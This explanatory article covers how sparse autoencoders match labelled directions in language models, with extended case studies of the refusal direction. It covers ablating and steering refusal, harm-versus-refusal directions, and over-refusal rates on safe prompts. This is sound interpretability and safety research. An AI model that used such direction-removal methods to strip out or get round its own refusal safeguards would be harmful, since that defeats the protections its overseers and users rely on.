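# Directions Found with Labels and Later Matched by Sparse Autoencoders

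## Labelled directions, sparse dictionaries and what counts as a match

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and much of the research on how these models work is an attempt to interpret those lists. Some researchers start with a concept, such as whether a statement is true, and use labelled examples to compute the direction in the numbers that separates true statements from false ones. Others train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the numbers into thousands or millions of recurring parts, and only then look at what the parts correspond to. Researchers used labels to find several directions, including the one behind chat models' refusals of harmful requests, before anyone checked whether a sparse autoencoder would also find them. How often it does depends heavily on what counts as a match.

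### Activations and directions

A model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of $d$ numbers for each token, called the activation. The activation can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions. The number $d$ is several hundred in small models and several thousand in larger ones.

A direction is a vector in the same space along which some property of the text varies. Take the dot product of an activation with a direction of length one and the result is a single number. If that number is high on French text and low on everything else, the direction stands for French. The conjecture that models store concepts this way in general is the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give it an exact form. The activation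 for a text $x$ is

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

where each $a_i$ is a fixed direction and $z_i(x)$, never negative, is the strength of feature $i$ in that text. At most $K$ of the $M$ strengths may be above zero at once. This sparsity condition carries the weight, because $M$ is much larger than $d$: there are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all sit at right angles to one another. Interpretability researchers call this crowding superposition. If only a few features are active at a time, it is still possible in principle to work out which ones.

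*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three claims that the word "linear" can cover: a simple classifier can read a concept off the activation, adding a direction to the activation changes what the model writes, and the activation is a sum of such directions. Work with labels mostly relies on the first two claims, while sparse autoencoders rely on the third, so the methods may not agree even where each of them works.

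### Directions from labels

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Collect a set $P$ of examples with the property and a set $Q$ without it, average the activations in each, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_p \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} a_q$$

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same activations. In the logistic version it estimates the probability that an activation $a$ has the property as

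$$\Pr(\text{property} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the estimates fit the labels as well as possible. The direction is $w$, scaled to length one.

These two recipes can disagree because the difference of means measures how the average activation shifts when the property is present, while a probe is trained to find a direction that separates the groups. Suppose the activations with the property are (2, 1) and (4, 3), and those without it are (0, 1) and (2, 3). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which lies along the first axis. That direction doesn't separate the groups, since (2, 1) and (2, 3) get the same score. A probe with weights (1, −1) and no offset gives both positives a score of 1 and both negatives a score of −1. As training continues, the weights grow and the probe's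 direction settles on (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the difference of means (a cosine of 0.71). The second coordinate doesn't predict the label by itself, since it takes the values 1 and 3 in both groups. But within each group it rises and falls with the first coordinate, so subtracting it removes that shared variation.

In real models the gap may be much smaller. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to compute a positive-versus-negative direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The difference of means and the logistic probe had a cosine of 0.99. The two least similar of the five had a cosine of 0.73, while none had a cosine above 0.024 with a random vector. The team interpreted the five as noisy estimates of one direction. If so, the noise limits how closely a later direction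 can be expected to match any one of them. A dictionary entry with a cosine of 0.8 to one of these estimates is about as close to it as some of the estimates are to each other.

A labelled direction is not ground truth either, because a direction found from a finite set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept (*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, 2026). The choice of negative examples matters most here. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are the names of people who are not politicians, the probe cannot tell "is a politician" from "is political", and if they are random tokens, it cannot tell "is a politician" from "is a person". As a partial check, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*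 (2026) takes the cosine between the average difference and the difference for each individual pair of examples. A low cosine means that the averaged direction fits few of the pairs it was computed from.

### Dictionaries learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation and tries to output the same activation, having squeezed it through a sparse code on the way. In the basic form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the two steps are

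$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $z$ is a list of $N$ numbers, one for each entry, or latent, of the dictionary. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for every latent, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Each latent also owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a constant. Training lowers the loss

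$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

whose first term is the rebuilding error and whose second is a penalty on the total strength of the active latents. The penalty pushes most latents to zero but also shrinks the ones that ought to be active. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred a variant called TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest scores, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. They scaled it to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

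This loss uses no concept labels, since its target is the input itself. The dictionary learns whichever vectors rebuild the common activations in the training text with a low penalty. For example, two latents pointing along the axes rebuild the activation (4, 3) perfectly with strengths 4 and 3, at a penalty of 7λ. One latent pointing along (0.8, 0.6) also rebuilds it perfectly, with strength 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If that activation is common enough, training favours the single latent, and a researcher whose labelled direction runs along the first axis may find no latent pointing that way. Finding a labelled direction in a dictionary is therefore somewhat informative, because training does not guarantee it.

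### Four tests of a match

The commonest test compares arrows. For a labelled direction $r$ and the decoder vector $d_j$ of latent $j$, compute

$$\cos(d_j, r) = \frac{d_j \cdot r}{\lVert d_j \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

for every latent and report the highest value. A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles. The test is cheap and needs no further text. It also ignores the encoder altogether. A decoder vector can point exactly the right way while its latent stays silent whenever the concept is present.

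A latent can match a feature's direction yet stay silent when the feature is present, at least in small constructed models. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that squeezed 32 known features into 8 dimensions. In the better SAE, all 22 features that the network represented well had a matching latent at a cosine of 0.90 or more. For two of them, the matching latent never fired in 500 samples containing the feature, though the cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998. The network had stored two features as opposite ends of one axis, and the SAE had used one latent for that axis. Because the encoder discards negative scores, the latent could fire for only one end. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as is usual, so both ends counted as found. The paper's headline figure of 77% silent matches is less informative because it comes from a deliberately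 degraded SAE, most of whose matches had cosines below 0.90. In a rerun, 3 of the 18 matches above that threshold were silent.

A high cosine also requires a single latent to represent the whole direction. When several latents share it, a match can be judged by how many are needed to reconstruct the direction. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum, describes one procedure. It runs every labelled example through the SAE and subtracts each latent's average activation on the negatives from its average on the positives. It keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute differences, fits a weighted sum of their decoder vectors to the labelled direction, and measures the squared length of the remainder as a fraction of the direction's squared length. In a good match, this fraction is small at small $k$.

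The encoder has to be run on individual examples because feeding it the labelled direction itself gives nearly meaningless output, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They tested a direction for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The most active latent had an activation of 95.04, but the same latent had an activation of 89.06 for a vector of all zeros, and the rest of the most active latents were nearly the same too. A difference between activations is much shorter than an activation and lacks the components common to all of them, so the encoder's built-in offsets dominate the output. It also needs negative amounts of some latents, which an SAE cannot express. Of the latents active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative set.

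Even when done properly, the rebuild test is easy to pass if $k$ is large. Any $d$ independent vectors can rebuild any direction in $d$ dimensions perfectly, whatever they mean. On average, $k$ random vectors account for $k/d$ of the squared length, which is only 3.1% for 32 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, so passing the test is informative with a handful of latents but not with several hundred. The test also doesn't show that any of the latents is meaningful by itself.

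The third test drops geometry and asks whether a latent fires at the right times. Gao and colleagues fit a logistic probe to each latent separately and keep the best:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is the label (1 or 0), $z_i$ is the score of latent $i$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the probe above. They ran it on 61 labelled tasks, and the scores improved as training went on although training never used the labels. This single-latent probe tests what the cosine leaves out. The errors are useful as well. As Gurnee and colleagues point out for single neurons, one that fires only on positives but misses many of them probably tracks something narrower than the label (French nouns, say, where the label is French), and one that catches all the positives along with much else is either tracking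 something broader or mixing unrelated concepts.

The test has its own limitations. A latent for a correlated concept can score well if the examples never separate the two concepts, and a poor score may be due to the encoder. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), changing how the encoder scores latents on Qwen3-8B raised the average single-latent result over eight datasets from 0.667 to 0.808, with no difference in reconstruction quality. Gao and colleagues add that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, since people chose the 61 tasks. A more serious problem is that SAEs with parts frozen at random values score nearly as well on such probes as trained ones, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

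In the last test, researchers remove the labelled direction from the model's activations while it runs and see how the output changes. For a direction $r$ of length one, this means replacing each activation $a$ with $a - (a \cdot r)\,r$. They then do the same with the latent's decoder vector. They can also add each vector instead of removing it. If the two vectors produce the same change, they match in the sense that matters for controlling a model. This test takes the most work of the four, and many people would call it the most convincing.

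The result of an intervention test depends on the exact intervention. In Bal's toy network, zeroing one of the two silent latents did nothing because it was already zero. Forcing the same latent on, with the sign reversed, raised the missing feature's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs, so the latent could produce the feature even though it was useless for detecting it. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also reports cases in which a direction's effect when added doesn't match what it predicts, and attributes them to how well the researchers' labels match the model's own distribution over answers. A large enough push in almost any direction disrupts a model and changes what it writes, so an intervention needs a control of equal size. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) argues that a random vector is a poor control, because it is nearly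 at right angles to the region where activations lie and may disrupt the model for that reason alone. The paper also uses a second control, made of decoder vectors of other latents drawn at random from the same dictionary.

### The chance floor

In a thousand dimensions, a cosine of 0.13 between two particular vectors would be remarkable, but it is about the highest value expected by chance among 32,768 cosines.

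For two random vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact density of the cosine $\rho$, which is proportional to $(1-\rho^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. For large $d$ this is very nearly a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The chance that one random vector has a cosine above $t$ with a fixed direction therefore shrinks roughly like $e^{-dt^2/2}$. With $N$ vectors, the expected number above $t$ is about $N e^{-dt^2/2}$, and the largest cosine sits near the point where that number falls to one:

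$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* uses dictionaries of 32,768 latents on activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which have 1,024 dimensions. The formula gives $\sqrt{20.8/1024}$, or 0.14, which is slightly high at these sizes; a more careful calculation gives about 0.13. The floor rises slowly as the dictionary grows, reaching only 0.18 at 16 million latents, but it rises quickly as the number of dimensions falls. It is about 0.4 for 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the set-up of a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues.

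A similarity threshold meant for one pair of vectors is too lenient for the best match in a large dictionary. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that in 768 dimensions three standard deviations equal a cosine of 0.108. That is a sensible threshold for a single comparison, but about forty of 32,768 random vectors would exceed it. Statisticians encountered this problem long before interpretability researchers did. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) proposes that a correlation picked as the best of many should have to exceed the 90th or 95th percentile of the best correlations that pure noise produces.

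The single-latent probe has the same weakness when labels are few. Bal used eight positive and eight negative prompts per concept when auditing an SAE for GPT-2 small. A latent with a 50% chance of firing on each prompt would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of classifying all sixteen correctly. Among 32,768 such latents, there is a 39% chance that at least one would do so. The remedy is to choose the latent on one set of examples and score it on another.

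All of this assumes that vectors are spread evenly in every direction, but real activations are not. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that the updates a given layer of a Llama model makes to the activations are concentrated in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. If both the labelled direction and the decoder vectors lay within 500 of those dimensions, the floor for 32,768 latents would be 0.20 instead of 0.07. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured average cosines above 0.90 between whole activations for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. A difference of means cancels whatever is common to both groups, so it should avoid most, though probably not all, of that inflation in cosine.

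Bal's audit of GPT-2 small suggests how uneven the floor can be in practice. One latent was the nearest match for 8 of 83 hand-written concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines from 0.30 to 0.70. The even-spread formula puts the floor for that dictionary at about 0.16, so all eight matches would count as discoveries, but it seems unlikely that they all are. Bal leaves the cause open, and it may be the labelled directions, which came from only sixteen prompts each. Whatever the cause, the floor has to be measured, either with random vectors that have the same uneven spread as the activations, like those Korznikov and colleagues use to initialise some of their SAEs, or with the same dictionary's matches to unrelated concepts.

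### Two questions about recall

Recall is the share of a list of known features that the dictionary finds, given a test for a match and a threshold. If 30 of 40 labelled directions have a latent above the threshold, recall is 75%. The number means little unless the test is stated. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng and colleagues, distinguishes recovery of the direction, judged by cosine, from recovery of the activations, judged by how well some latent's firing agrees with the feature's presence. Bal's better SAE found all 22 features by cosine, but 20 when the latent also had to fire.

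Whatever the test, this kind of recall measures only how many known features a dictionary finds, not whether it can show researchers something they had not thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base their defence of SAEs on that distinction. Detecting or steering a concept takes a concept that someone can already name as an input, and simpler methods did better than SAEs at these tasks in two large comparisons. But when someone asks which concepts predict how many people click on a headline, the concept is the output, and a labelled method cannot start without a guess. The answer might be a familiar concept such as surprise, which the researcher still could not have named in advance as the one that mattered.

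Recall cannot answer this second question directly, because nobody has a full list of features to measure it against. Recall on known features is at best indirect evidence, and good evidence only if the known features resemble the unknown ones. They may differ, because the concepts people think to label are likely to be common and easy to name. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg theorise that an SAE of limited size recovers the most prevalent features in its training text, and adds rarer ones as it grows. A dictionary could therefore find nearly all the labelled concepts and still be of little use for finding rare features that no one has described. It could also miss half the labelled concepts but contain the one concept that explains an odd piece of behaviour.

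## Case studies of the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and found that the resulting direction largely governs refusal in 13 open chat models. Refusal is a demanding test for a sparse autoencoder because researchers already know that this direction affects the model's behaviour, and they didn't choose it for being easy to interpret.

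The direction is also ambiguous. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the contrast mixes the harmfulness of the request with the model's upcoming refusal. Much of the later work with dictionaries tries to separate the two, which a difference of means can't do.

### One chat latent against 32 web-text latents

The interim report on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba, appeared on the Alignment Forum in 2024. Its team first trained an SAE on the Pile, a large public collection of web text, but no small set of that SAE's latents reconstructed the refusal direction well. They then trained a second SAE on LmSys-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and chatbots, and kept everything else the same. Both SAEs have 32,768 latents and the basic ReLU design, and both were trained on 400 million tokens of activations from the middle of the model.

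The two SAEs differed only modestly on the usual quality measures. On chat text, the chat-data SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the web-text SAE explained 75%. On web text, the chat-data SAE explained 74% and the web-text SAE explained 81%.

The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. In the rebuild test, it took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to outperform a single latent from the chat-data SAE. The team then looked at the passages where the top three latents of each SAE activated most strongly.

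| Training text | Latent | Average activation, harmful minus harmless | Where it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 25840 | +1.55 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Chat | 16770 | +0.92 | The same, often for requests with sexual content |
| Chat | 11816 | −0.79 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmless request |
| Web | 9542 | +1.18 | Formatting tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
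| Web | 26531 | +0.99 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| Web | 12276 | −0.84 | Formatting tokens at the end of a harmless request |

The team called these interpretations of the latents shallow. Two of the three web-text latents have no obvious connection with refusal, although they fire more strongly after harmful requests. The web-text latent with the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction is a different one, 25271, which fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and seems to respond to any mention of harm. The closest chat-data latent had a much higher cosine similarity. In an intervention test on 100 harmful requests, the chat-data latent affected refusal slightly more than the labelled direction did, while the web-text latent affected it less.

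The team's explanation is that web text contains plenty of harmful subject matter but few harmful requests, so giving one of 32,768 latents to those requests would do little to reduce the training loss.

They also trained two SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training, using the same conversations for one and the same web text for the other. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so the training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on only the users' side of the conversations, just 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the direction better than the web-text SAE.

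These results all come from one very small model, with a single SAE per text, so it is unknown how much they would change with a different random seed. The finding about base and chat models may also be partly specific to Qwen. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied dictionaries trained on base models to the chat versions in three model families. The dictionaries degraded noticeably less in Qwen 2.5 than in Gemma or Llama, which they attribute to the amount of conversation in Qwen's base training data. If the same is true of Qwen 1.5, swapping the base model for the chat model would matter less there than in other families.

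The evidence so far suggests that enlarging a web-text dictionary may not be enough for it to find the direction. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using two billion tokens of web text. Their SAE was twice as wide as the Qwen dictionaries and trained on five times as much text. They ran much the same rebuild test, ranking the latents by their activity in the chat version. One latent reached a cosine of 0.10, eight reached 0.30, and 64 reached 0.51.

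A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 latents account for 26% of the direction's squared length. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 64 random vectors would account for about 3%, so the latents capture much more of the direction than chance would, but they miss about three quarters of it. When the latents were ranked by their activity in the base model on the same requests, the top 64 reached a cosine of 0.34, and only 5 latents appeared in both lists. Galichin and colleagues infer that chat training mostly changes when existing latents fire, without creating new ones.

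The incomplete copy worked well in use despite its low cosine similarity. Adding the 64-latent version to the activations for harmless requests produced refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the version chosen on the base model.

### Separating harm from refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used these autoencoders to decompose the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they kept the 10 latents whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the labelled refusal direction. From these, they selected 20 by estimated effect on the first word of the model's reply.

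Without the cosine filter, the effect estimate often picked latents unrelated to refusal. Choosing by cosine alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, where the selected latents had little effect on refusal. The team thinks the filter favoured the layer that the labelled direction came from. They also concede that the search depends on how good the labelled direction is, and that it could not have found a refusal latent pointing in a different direction.

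To separate harm from refusal, they repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's list, and they named these refusal latents. They named the latents specific to some categories harm latents, which they take to encode topics such as violence or drugs. Intervening on the harm latents lowered the activity of the refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. The same intervention on a random set 100 times as large lowered it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. So the harm latents seem to contribute to the activity of the refusal latents, though the random set's effect in Llama is not small.

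A latent is named "refusal" if it appears for every kind of harm, but a latent for harm in general would too. Harmless requests that the model refused would have distinguished the two, but the experiment included none.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found the split that year, using labelled methods. Their paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can lead it to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. They also found that a model may internally judge a request harmless and still refuse it, a case that Yeo's counting rule doesn't cover.

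Later studies that used labels also find separate harmfulness and refusal directions, but differ on how far apart they are. *HARC* (2026) finds that the cosine between the two directions changes with depth, and that in Llama 3.1 8B they diverge most in the late layers. The pattern held across five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal are almost at right angles, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. In this model, the harm signal is weak and peaks in the middle of the network, while the refusal signal keeps growing into the late layers.

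In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts both by whether the model should refuse and by whether it did. The usual refusal direction runs from benign requests that the model answered to harmful requests that it refused. A direction built from benign requests that the model refused by mistake had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual direction in a large pool of prompts, and 0.39 with a version of the usual direction built from a smaller independent set. Judging by these figures, the labelled "refusal direction" is to a considerable extent a harm direction, and a latent that closely matches it has the same mixture of harm and refusal. However, mistaken refusals are rarer, and directions computed from them varied more between samples.

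### Eleven kinds of refusal

In their main experiment, Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts that a model either should not simply answer or tends to refuse by mistake. Some involve hate speech or crime, while others are too incomplete to answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. For each set, they took the difference of means between 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones.

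In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine between two of the 11 directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had cosines of 0.95 or more. Even so, adding any of the 11 changed how often the model refused in much the same way. Adding more of a direction made the model refuse both harmful and benign prompts more often.

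The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. When the team pushed Gemma along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, every refusal they classified cited the model's nature or its inability to act. Along the direction for help with crimes, 88% of refusals cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the "person" direction produced safety refusals more often than any other kind.

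Joad and colleagues used existing SAEs for Gemma and Llama to explain why such different directions act alike. They ranked latents by how much more often each fired on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered. The highest-ranked latents were mostly the same across the 11 sets. A longer tail of latents appeared in only one or a few sets, including latents for terse "I don't understand" replies and for legal disclaimers. When the team rebuilt each direction from its top-ranked latents, the average cosine similarity to the original ranged from 0.85 to 0.97.

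These figures are high, but part of the agreement comes from the way the team chose the latents. Each activation is the SAE's rebuilt version plus an error:

$$x = b + \sum_j z_j(x)\,d_j + e(x)$$

Average this over the refused prompts $P$ and over the benign prompts $Q$, then subtract. The constant $b$ drops out, and the labelled direction becomes

$$r = \sum_j \big(\bar z_j^{\,P} - \bar z_j^{\,Q}\big)\,d_j \;+\; \big(\bar e^{\,P} - \bar e^{\,Q}\big)$$

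When decoder vectors have equal length, the latents with the largest difference in average strength are therefore the largest terms in the sum that makes up $r$. Joad and colleagues ranked latents by how often they fire instead of how strongly, so this holds less exactly for their method, but the two rankings will usually put similar latents at the top. Choosing latents by the same contrast that defines the direction, then finding that they add up to it, is close to checking that the SAE reconstructs activations properly.

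The agreement is not guaranteed, because the error term could be large or the difference could be spread over hundreds of latents with small contributions. Both seem to have happened in Gemma 2 2B, where Galichin and colleagues used nearly the same selection and reached at most 0.51, even after fitting the weights. The two studies differ in model size, SAE design and whether the SAE was trained on a chat model, so the reason for the gap is unclear. At most, a cosine of 0.9 shows that this dictionary expresses the refusal contrast compactly, not that it picked out refusal independently of the labels. A useful control would be to run the procedure on a contrast with no special importance, such as questions about cooking against questions about sport. If that also gave 0.9, the refusal result would reflect the general quality of the SAE.

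Similar caution applies to the shared core. Joad and colleagues took the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each of the 11 sets. At the middle of the three layers they examined, 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists. But ten of the 11 sets use the same pool of benign prompts, which makes the lists more alike for reasons unrelated to refusal.

The overlap may also come from tied scores. The ranking uses a single token position, and an SAE of this kind typically has about a hundred latents active on a token. If fewer than 1,000 latents ever fire at that position, the bottom of each list consists of latents tied at zero, which would be sorted in the same order in all eleven lists. The 10 latents per set that the team used for steering are safer evidence, since adding randomly chosen latents had a much weaker effect.

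The core latents also lack stable meanings. The team had GPT-4 describe each latent from the prompts on which it fired most, and the description changed with the prompts. GPT-4 described latent 550 as representing commissioned "public-harm communications" on the combined data, but requests in an unsupported format on another subset. It described latent 7137 as representing requests with missing input in one setting and requests for malware in another. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents are sensitive to context. It could equally mean that the descriptions reflect whichever prompts GPT-4 was shown, in which case calling the core a "refusal" core is premature.

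### A cone of directions

All the comparisons so far treat the labelled direction as the target. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) question whether there is a single target. They searched for cone-shaped regions of activation space in which every vector controls refusal. Each cone contains all the sums, with non-negative weights, of a few basis vectors at right angles to one another. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.

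Two basis vectors of the same refusal cone both govern refusal, yet their cosine is zero. A vector through the middle of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, to each of the five basis vectors. If the difference of means lay along the middle and a latent lay along one edge, the latent would be a refusal direction but would still fail any strict cosine threshold. A low cosine to the direction that Arditi and colleagues defined is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary lacks a refusal latent.

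However, the search that found the cones optimised vectors for their effect on behaviour, so the model may not use every direction in a cone when it refuses a request. Similarly, a latent that triggers a behaviour when researchers add it may be one of many vectors that can do so. The result therefore does not show that the dictionaries found the directions the model uses.

### Tone and phrasing

Models also decline questions they can't answer, such as those about events after their training data ends. These refusals seem to differ internally from safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares 213 matched sets of prompts in six models. At every layer, the activations for the two kinds of refusal were less alike than those for the matching control prompts.

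The most detailed breakdown of a refusal direction into latents concerns this second kind of refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-1.7B to distinguish questions the model would decline from questions it would answer wrongly. He looked for the probe's direction in an SAE with 32,768 latents, ranking them by how the SAE encoded the direction, by cosine similarity to it, and by the difference in their activity between the two groups of questions.

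The top-ranked latents concern manner. One marks hedging about the present, another marks a stiff official register, and others mark politeness, "please", the first person and apology. Latent 2191 corresponds to the first word of the standard refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff". It was the only latent in the top eight of all three rankings, and it fired on every refusal but also on 49% of the wrong answers. The apology latent fired on 97% of refusals, but adding it never made the model apologise.

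Latent 2191 has a cosine of 0.16 or 0.25 with the probe's direction, depending on which questions Kazei used to train the probe. He compares this with a chance level of 0.02, which applies to a single pair of vectors. The best match in a dictionary of this size would reach about 0.10 by chance, so the latent is above chance, but by a smaller margin than he implies.

The match looks far better when tested by intervention. Adding latent 2191 turned the first word into a refusal opener for all 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, and it took about half the steering strength that the probe's direction needed. Only about a third of the resulting answers ended as refusals, because the model often began "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations also produced refusals about a third of the time. The latent seems to control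 how the reply starts, with the rest following from the words already written.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the labelled directions also disagreed, with the difference of means and the probe's direction 63 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.45). For sentiment in GPT-2 small, the two methods had given almost the same direction. Kazei thinks the difference of means picks up the topic and date of the question, while the probe relies mostly on the opening words. A reported cosine of 0.25 between a latent and "the" refusal direction is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which direction was used.

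### Steering with one latent

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released dictionaries of up to about 65,000 latents for the chat versions of Qwen3 and demonstrated them on refusal. They searched for a refusal latent using one harmful request and a written refusal. They kept the latents that were active on at least five tokens of the refusal and chose the one that was most effective when added.

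In Qwen3-4B, adding this latent raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution, from 69% to 95% for unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% for safe prompts. The latent therefore pushes the model towards refusing in general, roughly as Joad's 11 directions do.

He et al. computed a difference of means to choose a layer, but they compared the latent only with no intervention and with a random latent, not with the labelled direction. The random latent is also an awkward baseline. Adding it cut refusals of unsafe prompts to about 2%, far below the rate without intervention, which suggests that an addition of this size disrupts the model whatever its direction. The experiment shows that a latent chosen for its effect on refusal does affect refusal, but it can't show whether the labelled direction would have done better or worse.

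Two studies examined refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* uses an algorithm to approximate the refusal direction as a weighted sum of a few decoder vectors. These corresponded to several abstract refusal latents, and the post steers the model with combinations of them. The Qwen team noted that combinations were necessary in this case to compete with the labelled direction, whereas their own chat-data SAE needed a single latent. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that amplifying refusal latents made the model more resistant to attempts to talk it out of refusing, but lowered its scores on several unrelated benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

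Some more recent work builds on the match rather than testing it. *EmoRSS* (2026), which tries to reduce unnecessary refusals of emotionally worded requests, ranks the latents by their absolute cosine similarity with the labelled direction. It treats the space spanned by the top few as the model's refusal subspace. However, some latents will always rank highest, even if none is closer to the direction than chance would produce.

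### What the dictionaries added

The chat-data latent in Qwen 1.5 remains the best single result for recovering the refusal direction. It is less clear what dictionaries added to the labelled direction, because labels could have produced some of the additions, and in several cases they did.

Zhao and colleagues found the split between harm and refusal with a harmfulness direction. Much of Joad's tail follows the categories in the data. A latent for "I don't understand" replies appears for incomplete requests, and legal disclaimers appear for unqualified advice. The 11 labelled directions had already shown that refusals differ in style across these categories.

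Yeo and colleagues report a more practical gain from the dictionary. They trained classifiers on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on plain harmful requests mixed with disguised ones that the model had failed to refuse. A classifier using only the refusal latents scored 0.86 in Gemma, against 0.68 for a probe on the full activations. In Llama, the scores were 0.75 and 0.51. The test puts the probe at a disadvantage, because the probe was trained on labels for harm but tested on detecting refusal. Training a probe on refused and answered requests would give a fairer comparison.

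The best case for a real addition comes from Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), who looked in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* for what, early in Gemma 2 2B, leads the model to produce the refusal direction. Starting from the labelled direction at layer 15, they used gradients to compute which change to the layer 5 activations would strengthen it most, then looked for latents pointing the same way. Their test prompts were three harmless questions that they judged close to the border of refusal.

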